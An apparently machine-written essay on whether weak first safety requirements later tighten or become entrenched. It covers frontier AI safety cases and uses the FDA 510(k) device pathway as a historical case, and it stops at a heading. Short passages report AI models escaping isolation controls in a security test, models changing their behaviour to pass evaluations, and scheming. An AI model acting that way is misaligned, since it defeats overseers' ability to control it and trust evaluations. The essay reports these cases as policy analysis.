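# Do Weak Initial Safety Requirements Tighten or Become Entrenched? Historical Evidence and Its Bearing on AI Safety Cases

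## Safety cases and the choice of a weak starting requirement

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The company that runs a nuclear plant or a railway writes one, a reviewer looks for flaws in it, and a board or regulator then decides whether operation may begin. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in British nuclear regulation. The method spread to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, and is also used for healthcare, cars and high-rise buildings. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have wanted to use it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

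A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence is enough to support the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) sketches one for a chatbot open to the public. The claim is that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model is incapable of causing such harm because it has not crossed the red line for any of a list of dangerous capabilities. The evidence is test results, reports from outsiders who attacked the model, and expert opinion on where the red lines belong. The case allows for a year of improvement in prompting and tooling, plus some further training, after which the developer has to write a new one.

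People who write safety cases tend to skimp on the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, point to a published AI template that cites test results for the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without explaining how the results support it.

A checklist rule names the steps a firm must take, such as running certain tests or fitting a certain valve, and an inspector confirms that the firm took them. A safety case instead addresses the outcome, and it starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. The developer, who knows the system best, has to work out what could go wrong, and nobody needs to rewrite a regulation when a better test comes along. But as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, safety cases depend heavily on the reviewer's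 judgment. Bad cases will sometimes pass, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether the regulator did its job.

Here, a rule's "baseline" is the level of safety, or of proof of safety, that its first version demands. Anyone can find a checklist's baseline in its text, but with a safety case, how weak or strong the baseline is depends mostly on what the reviewer is willing to accept.

### What a frontier AI safety case can support in 2026

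*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024), an early framework for AI, sorts the available arguments for a model's safety into four families. An inability argument holds that the model is too weak to cause the harm in question. A control argument holds that outside measures, such as monitoring and isolation, would prevent the harm. A trustworthiness argument holds that the model could cause the harm but reliably won't, and a deference argument relies on other AI systems' judgment that the model is safe. Clymer and colleagues thought that justifying AI safety was far from a settled science.

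Buhl and colleagues judged in 2024 that developers could already make reasonable inability arguments, but that no well-established methods existed for the other kinds of safety argument. An inability argument stops working once a model is capable enough to cause the harm in question. By 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in major software and in some cases exploited them, according to *After Mythos* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The developer of such a model can hardly claim that it is too weak to help with a cyberattack, and has to rely on the less mature kinds of argument instead.

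Arguments from control, trustworthiness and deference have run into difficulties this year. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, during internal security tests, the company's own models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so the episode doesn't measure how a fully protected model would behave, but it does show a failure of isolation, the kind of measure a control argument relies on. Trustworthiness arguments are weaker if a model may change its behaviour to pass an evaluation, because good behaviour in the evaluation then proves little. Deference arguments have the same problem, since someone first has to establish that the vouching system is honest.

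Even the inability argument looks weak under close review. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the risk that the model might scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both top-human stealth and a working awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. Six outside reviewers assessed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised it as unusually explicit by industry standards but found that it never defines "severe harm". They also found that a key premise, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, was supported by a short analogy and no worked threat model. As counterexamples, they cited two accidents that involved no stealth: the faulty CrowdStrike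 update of July 2024, which hit 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, and the bad code that lost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012. Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold, so their objection depends on the CrowdStrike example. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it as a research exercise.

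Feakins and colleagues have a more basic complaint, that AI developers write their safety cases at the end of development. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and a clean test flight is one piece of evidence among many. AI safety cases mostly report that testing found no seriously harmful behaviour. OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and expressed doubt about how far they could match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

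### The proposal and the worry

The proposal is to require safety cases now, even though the method is immature. Developers would have to write them and regulators would have to read them. Both would learn from this, and the requirement would tighten as the method improved.

The best argument for this is that people learn to write safety cases by writing them. Buhl and colleagues say developers should not wait until the methodology is ready, because it is likely to be developed through writing cases. They also suggest that governments could start by requiring developers to submit a safety case, without giving the regulator power to block or punish. The regulator would gain practice, and the legislature could add powers if evidence of serious risk accumulated. AI companies have recently made a similar argument about frontier safety rules in general. In *The AI policy window is open. We need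 to act*, Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs, grants that the first step will be imperfect but calls waiting the greater risk. He adds that harmonising the rules of different states need not stop them from changing. OpenAI's policy blueprint also proposes agreeing on safeguards now, learning, and strengthening them later.

Buhl and colleagues are more cautious than the company. They warn decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, and they accept that regulators may want to wait until they can tell developers what a good case looks like. They see early cases as practice, but once a legislature writes the requirement into law, it may be hard to keep treating an approved case that way.

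That leads to the worry, which is that the first accepted case becomes the standard by which reviewers judge all later ones. Suppose a regulator approves one company's model on the strength of a certain set of tests. A second company submits the same tests for a similar model. To turn it down, the regulator must explain why evidence that was good enough in March is too thin in October, and the first company will be listening to the answer. (Why weak rules persist, and what loosens them, is a large subject of its own.)

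Defenders can reply that safety cases are meant to prevent lock-in. Buhl and colleagues prefer them to specific rules partly because such rules go out of date and are slow to change. The reply is convincing for techniques, since a developer is free to introduce a better test. It is less convincing for the level of proof, because a developer who already has approval has little reason to offer stronger proof. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that regulators could turn the best practices from safety cases into precise rules for later systems of similar capability. Feakins and colleagues object to a similar idea elsewhere in the AI literature, arguing that a safety case should change throughout the life of a system and that turning its arguments into fixed standards defeats the purpose.

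Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) provide a small example of one safety case building on another in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. In their invented trial scenario, a robotics company wants an AI agent to write its product code. They chose to study the risk of scheming because they could build on DeepMind's case and the outside review of it. The earlier case therefore shaped the later one, but they also withdrew an oversight warrant, a step of reasoning that their case had inherited, as the work went on. Revision may have been easier for them than for a developer, because they had a detailed critique to work from and no product to ship.

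The proposal depends on whether weak requirements are later tightened. If they usually are, starting with one does little harm and we can learn a lot from it. If they usually stay weak, it may be wiser to hold out for a stronger first requirement, at the risk of getting none. The question matters now because California and the EU already regulate frontier developers, as Kodama and Chen (2026) describe in *Frontier AI safety regulations*.

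### Four possible outcomes

A weak requirement can have four outcomes. The examples in the table are invented and all start from the same situation. A regulator wants proof that a model cannot help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and the first safety case it accepts relies on the model failing a written quiz.

| Outcome | Meaning | Invented example | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
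| Tightening | A later change makes the rule demand more | After three years the regulator also wants a trial in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with the model's help | A stricter text, and refusals or redesigns that the old version would not have caused |
| Entrenchment | The baseline persists after evidence has shown it to be too weak | A study finds that models which fail the quiz can still coach novices through the work. The regulator goes on accepting the quiz | A dated finding that the baseline was too weak, followed by years of the same practice |
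| Drift | The rule loses its protective effect because the world changes while its text does not | The quiz tests one model alone. Customers now run models in teams, with search tools and laboratory software | An unchanged text, and a shrinking share of the danger that it covers |
| Rollback | A later change makes the rule demand less | A new government lets developers sit the quiz once a year instead of once per model | A looser text, new exemptions, or a drop in inspections and refusals |

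A baseline is not entrenched just because it is old. A limit that has stood for forty years may have been right from the start, so the date of the contrary evidence matters a great deal. Drift can also turn into entrenchment. The rule is only drifting while nobody has noticed that teams of models can get past the quiz, but the weak baseline becomes entrenched as well once someone publishes the finding and the regulator leaves the quiz unchanged.

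Drift is possible in AI because the systems being regulated change every few months. In a document published alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind says that if a model stays under the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, the company will assume that models it develops before the next regular test also stay below the danger level. Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case noted that the company is meanwhile working to improve some of the abilities that the case relies on models lacking.

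### Stringency on paper and stringency in effect

A rule's stringency on paper, meaning what its text demands, can differ from its stringency in effect, meaning what it gets firms to do that they would not have done anyway. A legislature can double the length of the required document without changing how firms work. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", meaning a safety case that a firm produces to confirm a decision it has already made. Barrett and colleagues see this danger growing with AI. A good safety case used to be decent evidence that its writers understood the system, but it is becoming weaker evidence because developers are in a hurry and AI tools can produce coherent-looking text.

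The gap can also open in the other direction, as reviewers gain experience, ask harder questions, and apply a stricter standard under the same words, "safe enough". Safety cases are especially prone to these silent shifts in either direction because their text leaves so much undefined. DeepMind's reviewers had to define severe harm themselves and settled on losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A more lenient reader could have set the threshold a hundred times higher without any change to the text. Their review took about four person-months, and a regulator that can spend only a week on each case will in practice be applying a weaker rule.

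Comparing two versions of a regulation shows how its text changed, but changes in its effect are much harder to document. Catastrophes are too rare to count year by year, and a fall in ordinary accidents may come from better technology or from the closure of the worst plants. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. Indirect signs are more useful: applications that a regulator refused, designs that a firm changed under questioning, money it spent, and above all a comparison with similar firms that the rule did not cover.

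The well-known historical cases are also a biased sample. Scholars write about a rule after an explosion, a bank collapse or a lawsuit that reaches a high court. They write almost nothing about rules that an agency quietly adjusted every few years, or about weak rules whose harm nobody measured, which may be the most common kind of entrenchment. The record also leaves out requirements that were never adopted because their supporters held out for something stronger, and these are the cases that defenders of a weak start would most like to compare with. So if six of eight famous rules tightened, that would not mean a new rule has a 75 percent chance of tightening. A well-documented case can still show how, and under what conditions, a rule came to tighten or stay weak, and researchers can then check whether AI regulation meets those conditions.

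## Why a weak rule might persist and why it might tighten

### The argument for persistence

The main reason to expect a weak rule to stay weak is path dependence. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) uses the term for processes in which each step in one direction makes another in that direction more likely, because switching keeps getting harder. Economists call this increasing returns. Pierson illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The mix of colours eventually settles, but nobody can predict the final proportions at the start. If the first ball is red, the urn becomes two-thirds red, and two-thirds becomes the best forecast of the final mix. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, another draw shifts the mix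 by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Small accidents early on can leave an economy stuck with the worse technology, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not be enough to change that. Pierson argues that laws and institutions are at least as prone to such lock-in. For a safety rule, the argument has four premises: firms invest around the rule, every year adds installations that a change would disturb, those who gain from the rule organise, and any revision must pass several bodies that can each block it (veto points).

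Firms invest around rules. A company builds a laboratory for the required test, its staff learn what evidence the reviewer accepts, and its suppliers and insurers start relying on the same test. Liebowitz and Margolis objected in 1995 that such investment rarely keeps a market on a worse option for long, since investors who see a better long-run option will pay for the switch. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for one, and that a badly performing public body seldom has a competitor that could take its customers. That seems right, but another objection is that much of what a firm builds for a weak rule is still useful under a strict one. A company that already has a safety department can meet the next requirement more cheaply than one that has none. Investment may therefore entrench the type of evidence more than the amount, which would make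 tightening harder when a stricter rule needs a different type of evidence and the old laboratory becomes worthless.

The growing number of installations is a problem only if the new rule applies to all of them. A regulator can exempt existing installations, which makes the change cheaper but leaves the old risks in place.

The best account of who organises is Blais and Wagner's *Emerging Science, Adaptive Regulation, and the Problem of Rulemaking Ruts* (2008). When an agency writes its first pollution standard, firms disagree about which version they want. Ten years later they all operate under the same standard and can oppose a stricter one together. They have also used the equipment for years and know it better than the agency does. Environmental groups, meanwhile, have turned to other issues, because a lawsuit over a technical revision is expensive and brings no publicity. Blais and Wagner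 searched the internet for news articles about these industry standards and found none.

Blais and Wagner also counted how many standards the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had revised. The EPA had 1,122 industry standards under the Clean Water Act, on average about 22 years old, and had left more than 72 percent of them unrevised. Under the Clean Air Act, it had left about half unrevised. Of the 14 air revisions they examined closely, ten were minor or technical, and one loosened the standard by exempting some large gas turbines in rural areas. They assumed, without checking, that pollution control had improved enough over thirty years to justify stricter standards. The assumption is reasonable but untested, so the count is evidence of inactivity but not quite of entrenchment.

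The main evidence that agencies do revise their rules comes from a later study that Wagner co-wrote. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2016) traced 183 rules at three US agencies and found that the agencies had revised 73 percent of them at least once, making 462 revisions in total. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Blais and Wagner ignored any change made within a year of the previous one, while the later study counted corrections and postponements. One of its revisions changed "of" to "or" in a table. Another changed "should" to "shall", which turned advice about concrete construction into a legal duty. A third exempted a whole group of industries from a permit programme for cleaning solvents, with no public comment beforehand. In the EPA's chemical-testing programme, nearly all the outside requests for changes came from the regulated companies. So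 agencies revise their rules often, but we cannot tell from the count how often they make them stricter.

Lawyers call the veto-point problem "ossification", a term that McGarity (1992) popularized in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*. Presidents, courts and Congress each added analyses and reviews that a US agency must complete before it can issue a rule. Revising a rule requires the same procedure as making one. Blais and Wagner think courts examine revisions even more closely, because courts presume that the settled rule is better.

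Opponents of a stricter rule can benefit from drift without winning a vote. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, found that American social programmes had kept most of their formal structure since the 1970s while covering a shrinking share of the risks people face. Hacker argues that much of this drift was deliberate, because people who disliked the programmes but could not abolish them blocked updates instead.

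Scholars disagree about how bad ossification is. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) studied 2,718 rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990, and found that rules took only slightly longer to finish after 1976 than before. Blais and Wagner caution that the totals for all rulemaking in such studies can hide the obscure, technical revisions where delay is worst. The Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification* points out that veto points also slow rollback. In the 1983 *State Farm* decision, which lawyers often blame for ossification, the Supreme Court stopped the Reagan administration from scrapping a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. Veto points protect whatever is already law, which is a reason to care a lot about the first version of a rule.

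### The argument for tightening

In *Going by the Book* (1982), Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan described a "regulatory ratchet": officials find it easy to add requirements and hard to remove them, so regulation only gets heavier. They meant this as a criticism, but it also gives people who favor starting with a weak rule a reason to hope that it will tighten. However, an agency can add a new requirement every year without tightening the weak limit it set at the start.

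Supporters of a weak start can also point out that compliance tends to get cheaper. Engineers find better methods and equipment makers compete, so a requirement that would have ruined firms in the first year may be a minor expense in the tenth. Blais and Wagner doubt that this happens by itself. Most of the demand for pollution-control equipment comes from regulation, and if the standard never changes, few people will pay to develop something better. The regulator then sees no better technology on the market and leaves the standard alone. Costs can still fall for reasons unrelated to the rule, as when computing gets cheaper.

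Knowledge of harm usually grows too, and a rule can speed this up by making firms report what goes wrong. But a regulator may learn slowly or fail to act on what it learns. Pierson notes that politics has no equivalent of prices or profits to show that a decision was a mistake, and that people tend to filter out evidence against what they already believe. Blais and Wagner cite scientists who complained that the EPA's required pesticide tests did not adequately check for harm to the nervous system or to developing children. The requirement stayed as it was despite their complaints.

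Some businesses come to want stricter rules. The political scientist David Vogel called one version of this the "California effect". California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers built cars to meet them to avoid losing the state's buyers. After that they had less reason to fight the same limits elsewhere, and some reason to want their rivals to bear the cost as well. Established firms may also like a strict rule because it keeps newcomers out. The California effect requires a strict market that is too big to abandon and a product that firms prefer to make the same way everywhere. It doesn't extend to rules on factory pollution, because a firm can clean up a factory in California without changing one in Ohio. It also requires somebody to adopt a strict rule first, so it explains how strict rules spread better than it explains how weak ones tighten.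 Safety professionals may not support tightening either, because auditors and engineers make their living from the present version of a rule, and someone trained in one method may not welcome its replacement.

Fear of blame can also push officials towards strictness, because deaths caused by something they approved are likely to be reported, while the drawbacks of excessive caution are hard to see. This argument is convincing for sudden accidents with an obvious cause, but much less so for pollution that slightly shortens many lives, because nobody can name the victims or the decision that harmed them. Hacker observes that drift tends to look natural or accidental, which makes it hard to blame anyone for it. The drawbacks of caution are also not always hidden, since firms that have to pay for it complain and usually give figures.

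### A worked example

Suppose a stricter rule would bring benefits of 100. Proving the case for it costs the regulator 20, and compliance costs 1 per installation. The regulator can adopt the rule only if the benefits exceed the costs.

In year 1, with 50 installations, the net benefit of a stricter rule is 100 − 20 − 50 = 30, so the rule passes. By year 5, with 120 installations, the net benefit is 100 − 20 − 120 = −40, so the same rule fails. Keeping the weak rule is then the better choice, even if nobody is lazy or corrupt, although everyone would have gained from tightening it in year 1.

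If the unit cost of compliance falls by 20 percent a year, after four years it is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and the total cost for 120 installations is about 49. The net benefit is about 31, so the rule again passes the cost-benefit test.

The table fills in the years between, assuming that the number of installations grows at a steady rate of about 24.5 percent a year.

| Year | Installations | Net benefit, constant unit cost | Net benefit, cost falls 10% a year | Net benefit, cost falls 20% a year |
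|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 62 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| 3 | 77 | 3 | 17 | 30 |
| 4 | 96 | −16 | 10 | 31 |
| 5 | 120 | −40 | 1 | 31 |

The outcome depends on how fast the installed base grows and how fast the unit cost of compliance falls. If the unit cost falls by 10 percent a year, the rule barely passes in year 5 and fails in year 6 if the growth continues. The total cost stays level only if the unit cost falls by almost 20 percent a year, which would offset the growth in installations.

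Two assumptions matter a lot. The first is that the cost of proof stays at 20, but opponents and courts can push it up. If it rises to 60, the rule fails in year 5 even with the 20 percent annual fall in costs (100 − 60 − 49 = −9). The second is that the benefits stay at 100, which is pessimistic, because more installations usually put more people at risk. If the benefits were 2 per installation, they would reach 240 by year 5, and the rule would pass by a margin of 100 even with no fall in costs. The obstacle would then be political, because the firms would attend the hearing and the public, which would gain more than the firms lost, would not.

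### Whether weak rules help or hinder strong ones

Campaigners also want to know whether passing a weak rule makes a strong one more or less likely. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) writes that a weak rule may get politicians used to regulating AI, or it may give them an excuse to stop ("we already have these rules in place, why do we need more?"). Dickens looked briefly at the literature and found examples of both but no clear pattern. Even where a strong rule followed a weak one, a change in public opinion may have caused both.

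The most rigorous study he found was a 1983 review of experiments on the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a bigger one later. The results were mixed, and some showed the opposite effect. Even consistent results would be weak evidence about legislatures, which have to deal with lobbyists and products already in use, unlike a person answering a small request.

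Dickens concludes that weak rules are good and strong ones much better. He thinks campaigners could probably spend their time better than on weak rules, but that publicly supporting a weak bill has little downside if no stronger bill is competing with it. This is sensible, but it treats weak rules as more alike than they are. Some of the rules he lists, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, mainly produce information. Later campaigners can use that information to argue for stricter rules, and firms gain little from such rules that they would want to defend. By contrast, a firm that holds an approval has something to lose if the standard rises. A safety-case requirement could work either way, depending on whether the regulator only reads the case or also uses it to allow the product onto the market.

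## Approval by comparison with earlier products: the FDA 510(k) pathway

Section 510(k) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a manufacturer to notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 90 days before it puts a new medical device on the market. Congress did not intend this notice to be a major form of review, but it has become a way to get permission to sell. The FDA now clears more than 3,000 devices a year through it, based on whether each new device is comparable to an earlier one, called its predicate. In most cases, nobody assesses whether either device is safe in its own right.

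### The 1976 law

Until 1976, the FDA reviewed almost no medical devices before they went on sale, though it did review new drugs. Congress changed this after a series of injuries. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review the FDA had requested, gives the example of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that went on sale in late 1970. By 1975, reports had linked it to at least 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages.

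The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, only have to follow general rules, such as those on manufacturing and labelling. For Class II devices, such as powered bone drills, the FDA could also write a performance standard, a technical specification for each type of device. Class III devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer has to supply evidence, usually including clinical data, that the device is reasonably safe and effective.

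Applying this at once to everything on the market would have taken devices away from doctors and patients, so Congress let existing devices stay. Expert panels sorted them into classes by type, but neither the panels nor the FDA assessed the safety of individual products. An existing Class III device could stay on sale until the FDA issued a regulation requiring approval applications for its type. Until then, competitors could also sell new devices of that type if they were "substantially equivalent" to a device from before the law, a phrase that Congress later reused for tobacco. Shutting competitors out would have given the established makers a monopoly and a reason to delay the review. A new device that was not substantially equivalent to any earlier device went into Class III automatically.

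The industry lawyers who helped write the 510(k) provision did not expect equivalence to matter for long. In *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?*, O'Reilly (2019) recalls negotiating the text as a junior lawyer for Procter & Gamble. He describes the 510(k) notice as a temporary measure until the FDA had classified devices and written standards for them. He also says companies rushed to get products onto the market before the law took effect. His employer's Memphis factory sent a few cases of hospital supplies to a warehouse across the Mississippi border so that the products would count as "old" devices.

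### How a temporary route became the main one

Congress set no deadline for ending the interim reliance on 510(k) review, and the FDA lacked the staff to end it. In 1987 the agency told Congress that reviewing an application for premarket approval took more than 1,200 staff hours on average, compared with 20 for a 510(k) notice. It was receiving over 5,000 notices and about 100 applications a year. According to the Institute of Medicine, moving 1 percent of new products to premarket approval could have required 25 more employees. The FDA also estimated that a single performance standard would take 40 staff-years to write, and Class II contained about 1,100 types of device. By 1987 it had written no standards and had not called for approval applications for any of the roughly 140 Class III types that were on sale before the law.

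The FDA interpreted "substantially equivalent" generously. The House committee behind the 1976 law had written that differences in materials, design or energy source would bear on safety, and that devices with such differences should go into Class III. The FDA nevertheless cleared many devices with substantial technical changes, including computerised versions of older equipment. It also began to accept chains of equivalence, in which a new device was equivalent to an earlier one, which was equivalent to one before it, and so on back to a device sold before 1976. From 1976 to 2009, it found devices not equivalent in only 1 to 4 percent of each year's notices.

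In 1990 Congress wrote the generous interpretation into law. Under the Safe Medical Devices Act, a new device may differ technically from its predicate if it is as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety. The predicate no longer needs a link to 1976 and can be almost any device cleared through 510(k). The House report on the act predicted that the standard would slowly rise by itself as better devices reached the market and became predicates.

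The manufacturer chooses the predicate, the earlier device with which its own is compared. It need not choose the best one on sale, and the FDA cannot insist on a better one. Each clearance also binds the agency as a precedent unless it rescinds the decision or forces the device off the market, which it rarely does. The Institute of Medicine reports an FDA estimate that 29 percent of cleared devices either never went on sale or are no longer available. These devices can still serve as predicates. The weakest lawful predicate therefore sets the baseline, however much the rest of the market improves.

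The table compares the two routes. The costs and fees come from *Medical Devices* (2009), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The 2025 totals come from a search of the FDA's databases by the consultancy Emergo by UL.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer asks | Is this device as safe and effective as its predicate? | Is this device reasonably safe and effective? |
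| Average cost of a review to the FDA, 2005 | about $18,200 | about $870,000 |
| Standard fee for the applicant, 2009 | $3,693 | $200,725 |
| Devices authorised in 2025 | 3,238 | 41 |

The last row exaggerates the contrast a little, because the FDA also approved 2,210 supplements, which are changes to devices that already had premarket approval. It authorised another 27 devices through De Novo, a route for devices of modest risk that have no predicate. Most simple devices are exempt from review. In GAO's count of devices that manufacturers listed from 2003 to 2007, 67 percent were exempt, 31 percent had come through 510(k) and 1 percent through premarket approval.

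### The ancestry of one hip implant

In July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a hip replacement in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. Its maker, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, had not run a clinical study. Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, but 32 years after the 1976 law the FDA had still not called for approval applications for them, so a comparison with earlier products was enough.

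In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg used FDA files to reconstruct the comparison. The chain ran back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 cup components and 15 heads and sleeves. It ended with three hip implants from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients who received them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other implants.

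DePuy based its case for equivalence on the implant's surface, its metal-on-metal joint and its head size, which was similar to but larger than that of earlier implants. Each feature had a precedent, but no earlier device had combined them, according to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a split predicate. It lets a manufacturer build a new device from familiar parts without testing how they behave together.

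In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 percent of patients with the ASR XL had needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year. By then about 93,000 people had received some type of ASR hip, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. *Framing the failure of medical implants* notes that the Australian registry had already reported high rates of repeat surgery for the ASR in 2007 and for the ASR XL in September 2008, two months after the American clearance. Ardaugh and colleagues think a trial might have caught the problem, since it was visible in the Australian data after nine months.

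Long chains are risky even if every step is reasonable. RAPS reported that a study in *The Lancet* found that the failure rate of metal-on-metal hips rose by 2 percent for each extra millimetre of head size. In an invented chain, suppose the first hip fails in 5 percent of patients and each successor has a head 2 millimetres wider. The second hip then fails in 5.2 percent. A trial would need about 190,000 patients in each group to detect that difference reliably (80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level), so no reviewer could reasonably demand one. After ten such steps, the head is 20 millimetres wider and the failure rate is 5 × 1.02²⁰, or about 7.4 percent. A trial comparing the last hip with the first would need only about 1,500 patients in each group, but the law never requires that comparison. The same problem could arise wherever each product only has to match an earlier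 one, which is a reason to watch how developers use the reference models in the EU's code of practice for AI.

Most steps in real chains are probably smaller than these. GAO examined FDA files from 2005 to 2007 and estimated that 86 percent of cleared Class II and III devices had the same technological characteristics as their predicates. But GAO also mentions that a device could be the twentieth iteration of a type sold before 1976. If each step has a 14 percent chance of introducing a new technological characteristic, a chain of 20 steps has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such change.

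The ASR XL is also a single case, and the researchers picked it because it had failed. They did not trace the ancestry of successful hip implants, which may go back to the same three discontinued models.

### High-risk devices and recalls

GAO found that from 2003 to 2007 the FDA received 342 submissions for Class III devices through the 510(k) pathway and cleared 228 of them, covering 24 types of device. The FDA flagged 66 percent of the 228 in its databases as implantable, life-sustaining or otherwise a significant risk, compared with 25 percent of cleared Class II submissions. Thirty-nine of the clearances were for four types of device that the FDA had identified in 1994 as posing an unreasonably high risk to the public.

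The continued use of the 510(k) pathway for Class III devices is a case of entrenchment. Congress had always meant these devices to go through premarket approval, and in 1990 it ordered the FDA to set a schedule for those still eligible for 510(k) clearance. The FDA published a strategy in 1994 but gave no completion dates. When GAO asked for a time frame in 2008, officials said they would act as resources and priorities permitted. That October, 20 of the 24 types could still use the 510(k) pathway. In December 2012, 19 Class III types were eligible.

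The Institute of Medicine went further than GAO, objecting to the test itself as well as to its use for high-risk devices. It concluded that 510(k) cannot become an evaluation of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard is equivalence to any previously cleared device. It advised the FDA not to spend more money on improving the pathway, but instead to collect the information needed to design a replacement for Congress to enact.

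The Supreme Court had already taken a similar view of clearance in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). The maker of a failed pacemaker lead argued that federal regulation of the device shielded the company from a patient's lawsuit. The Court disagreed, partly because the FDA had only found the lead equivalent to earlier ones and had not judged it safe. Patients injured by a 510(k) device can therefore still sue, which gives manufacturers some reason to exceed the legal minimum.

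However, the Institute did not find that 510(k) devices were generally dangerous. It said it did not believe there was a public-health crisis, and that years of clinical use gave at least some confidence in the older devices. But it also said that the data on how devices performed after sale were too poor to be a useful guide to their safety, so its reassurance is weak evidence either way.

Two studies published in *JAMA* in January 2023 looked at predicates more directly. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices that had undergone a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. The researchers could identify predicates for 127, and 56 of those (44 percent) had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall. They also examined 265 later devices that had used the recalled ones as predicates. Compared with matched controls, devices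 whose predicates had a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves (95 percent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Inherited design flaws would explain this, but it might also be partly due to careless manufacturers using their own earlier products as predicates.

The other study covered about 35,000 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. MedTech Dive reports that devices citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81 percent more likely than average to be recalled. Devices that cited older predicates, though, were less likely to be recalled, which weakens critics' argument that old predicates are the main problem. A recent predicate may have faults that nobody has found yet because it lacks the track record of a device used for twenty years.

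Raw recall counts can mislead because 510(k) devices outnumbered those with premarket approval by about 31 to 1 in GAO's count. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* cites an analysis of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, of which 80, or 71 percent, involved 510(k) devices. Per device, however, recalls were more common after premarket approval. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers 2008 to 2017, put the chance of a recall within nine years at 12.6 percent after 510(k) clearance and 32 percent after premarket approval. For Class I recalls, the figures were 0.9 and 5.8 percent.

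Recall rates under the two routes can't show whether stricter review makes devices worse, because the FDA sends the riskiest devices to premarket approval, and a faulty heart valve is more likely to cause a serious recall than a faulty bone drill. A fair test would compare similar devices under each route, and none of these studies does that. Still, premarket approval doesn't guarantee safety. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade had serious recalls, and that no consistent characteristics would have identified them beforehand.

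### What did tighten

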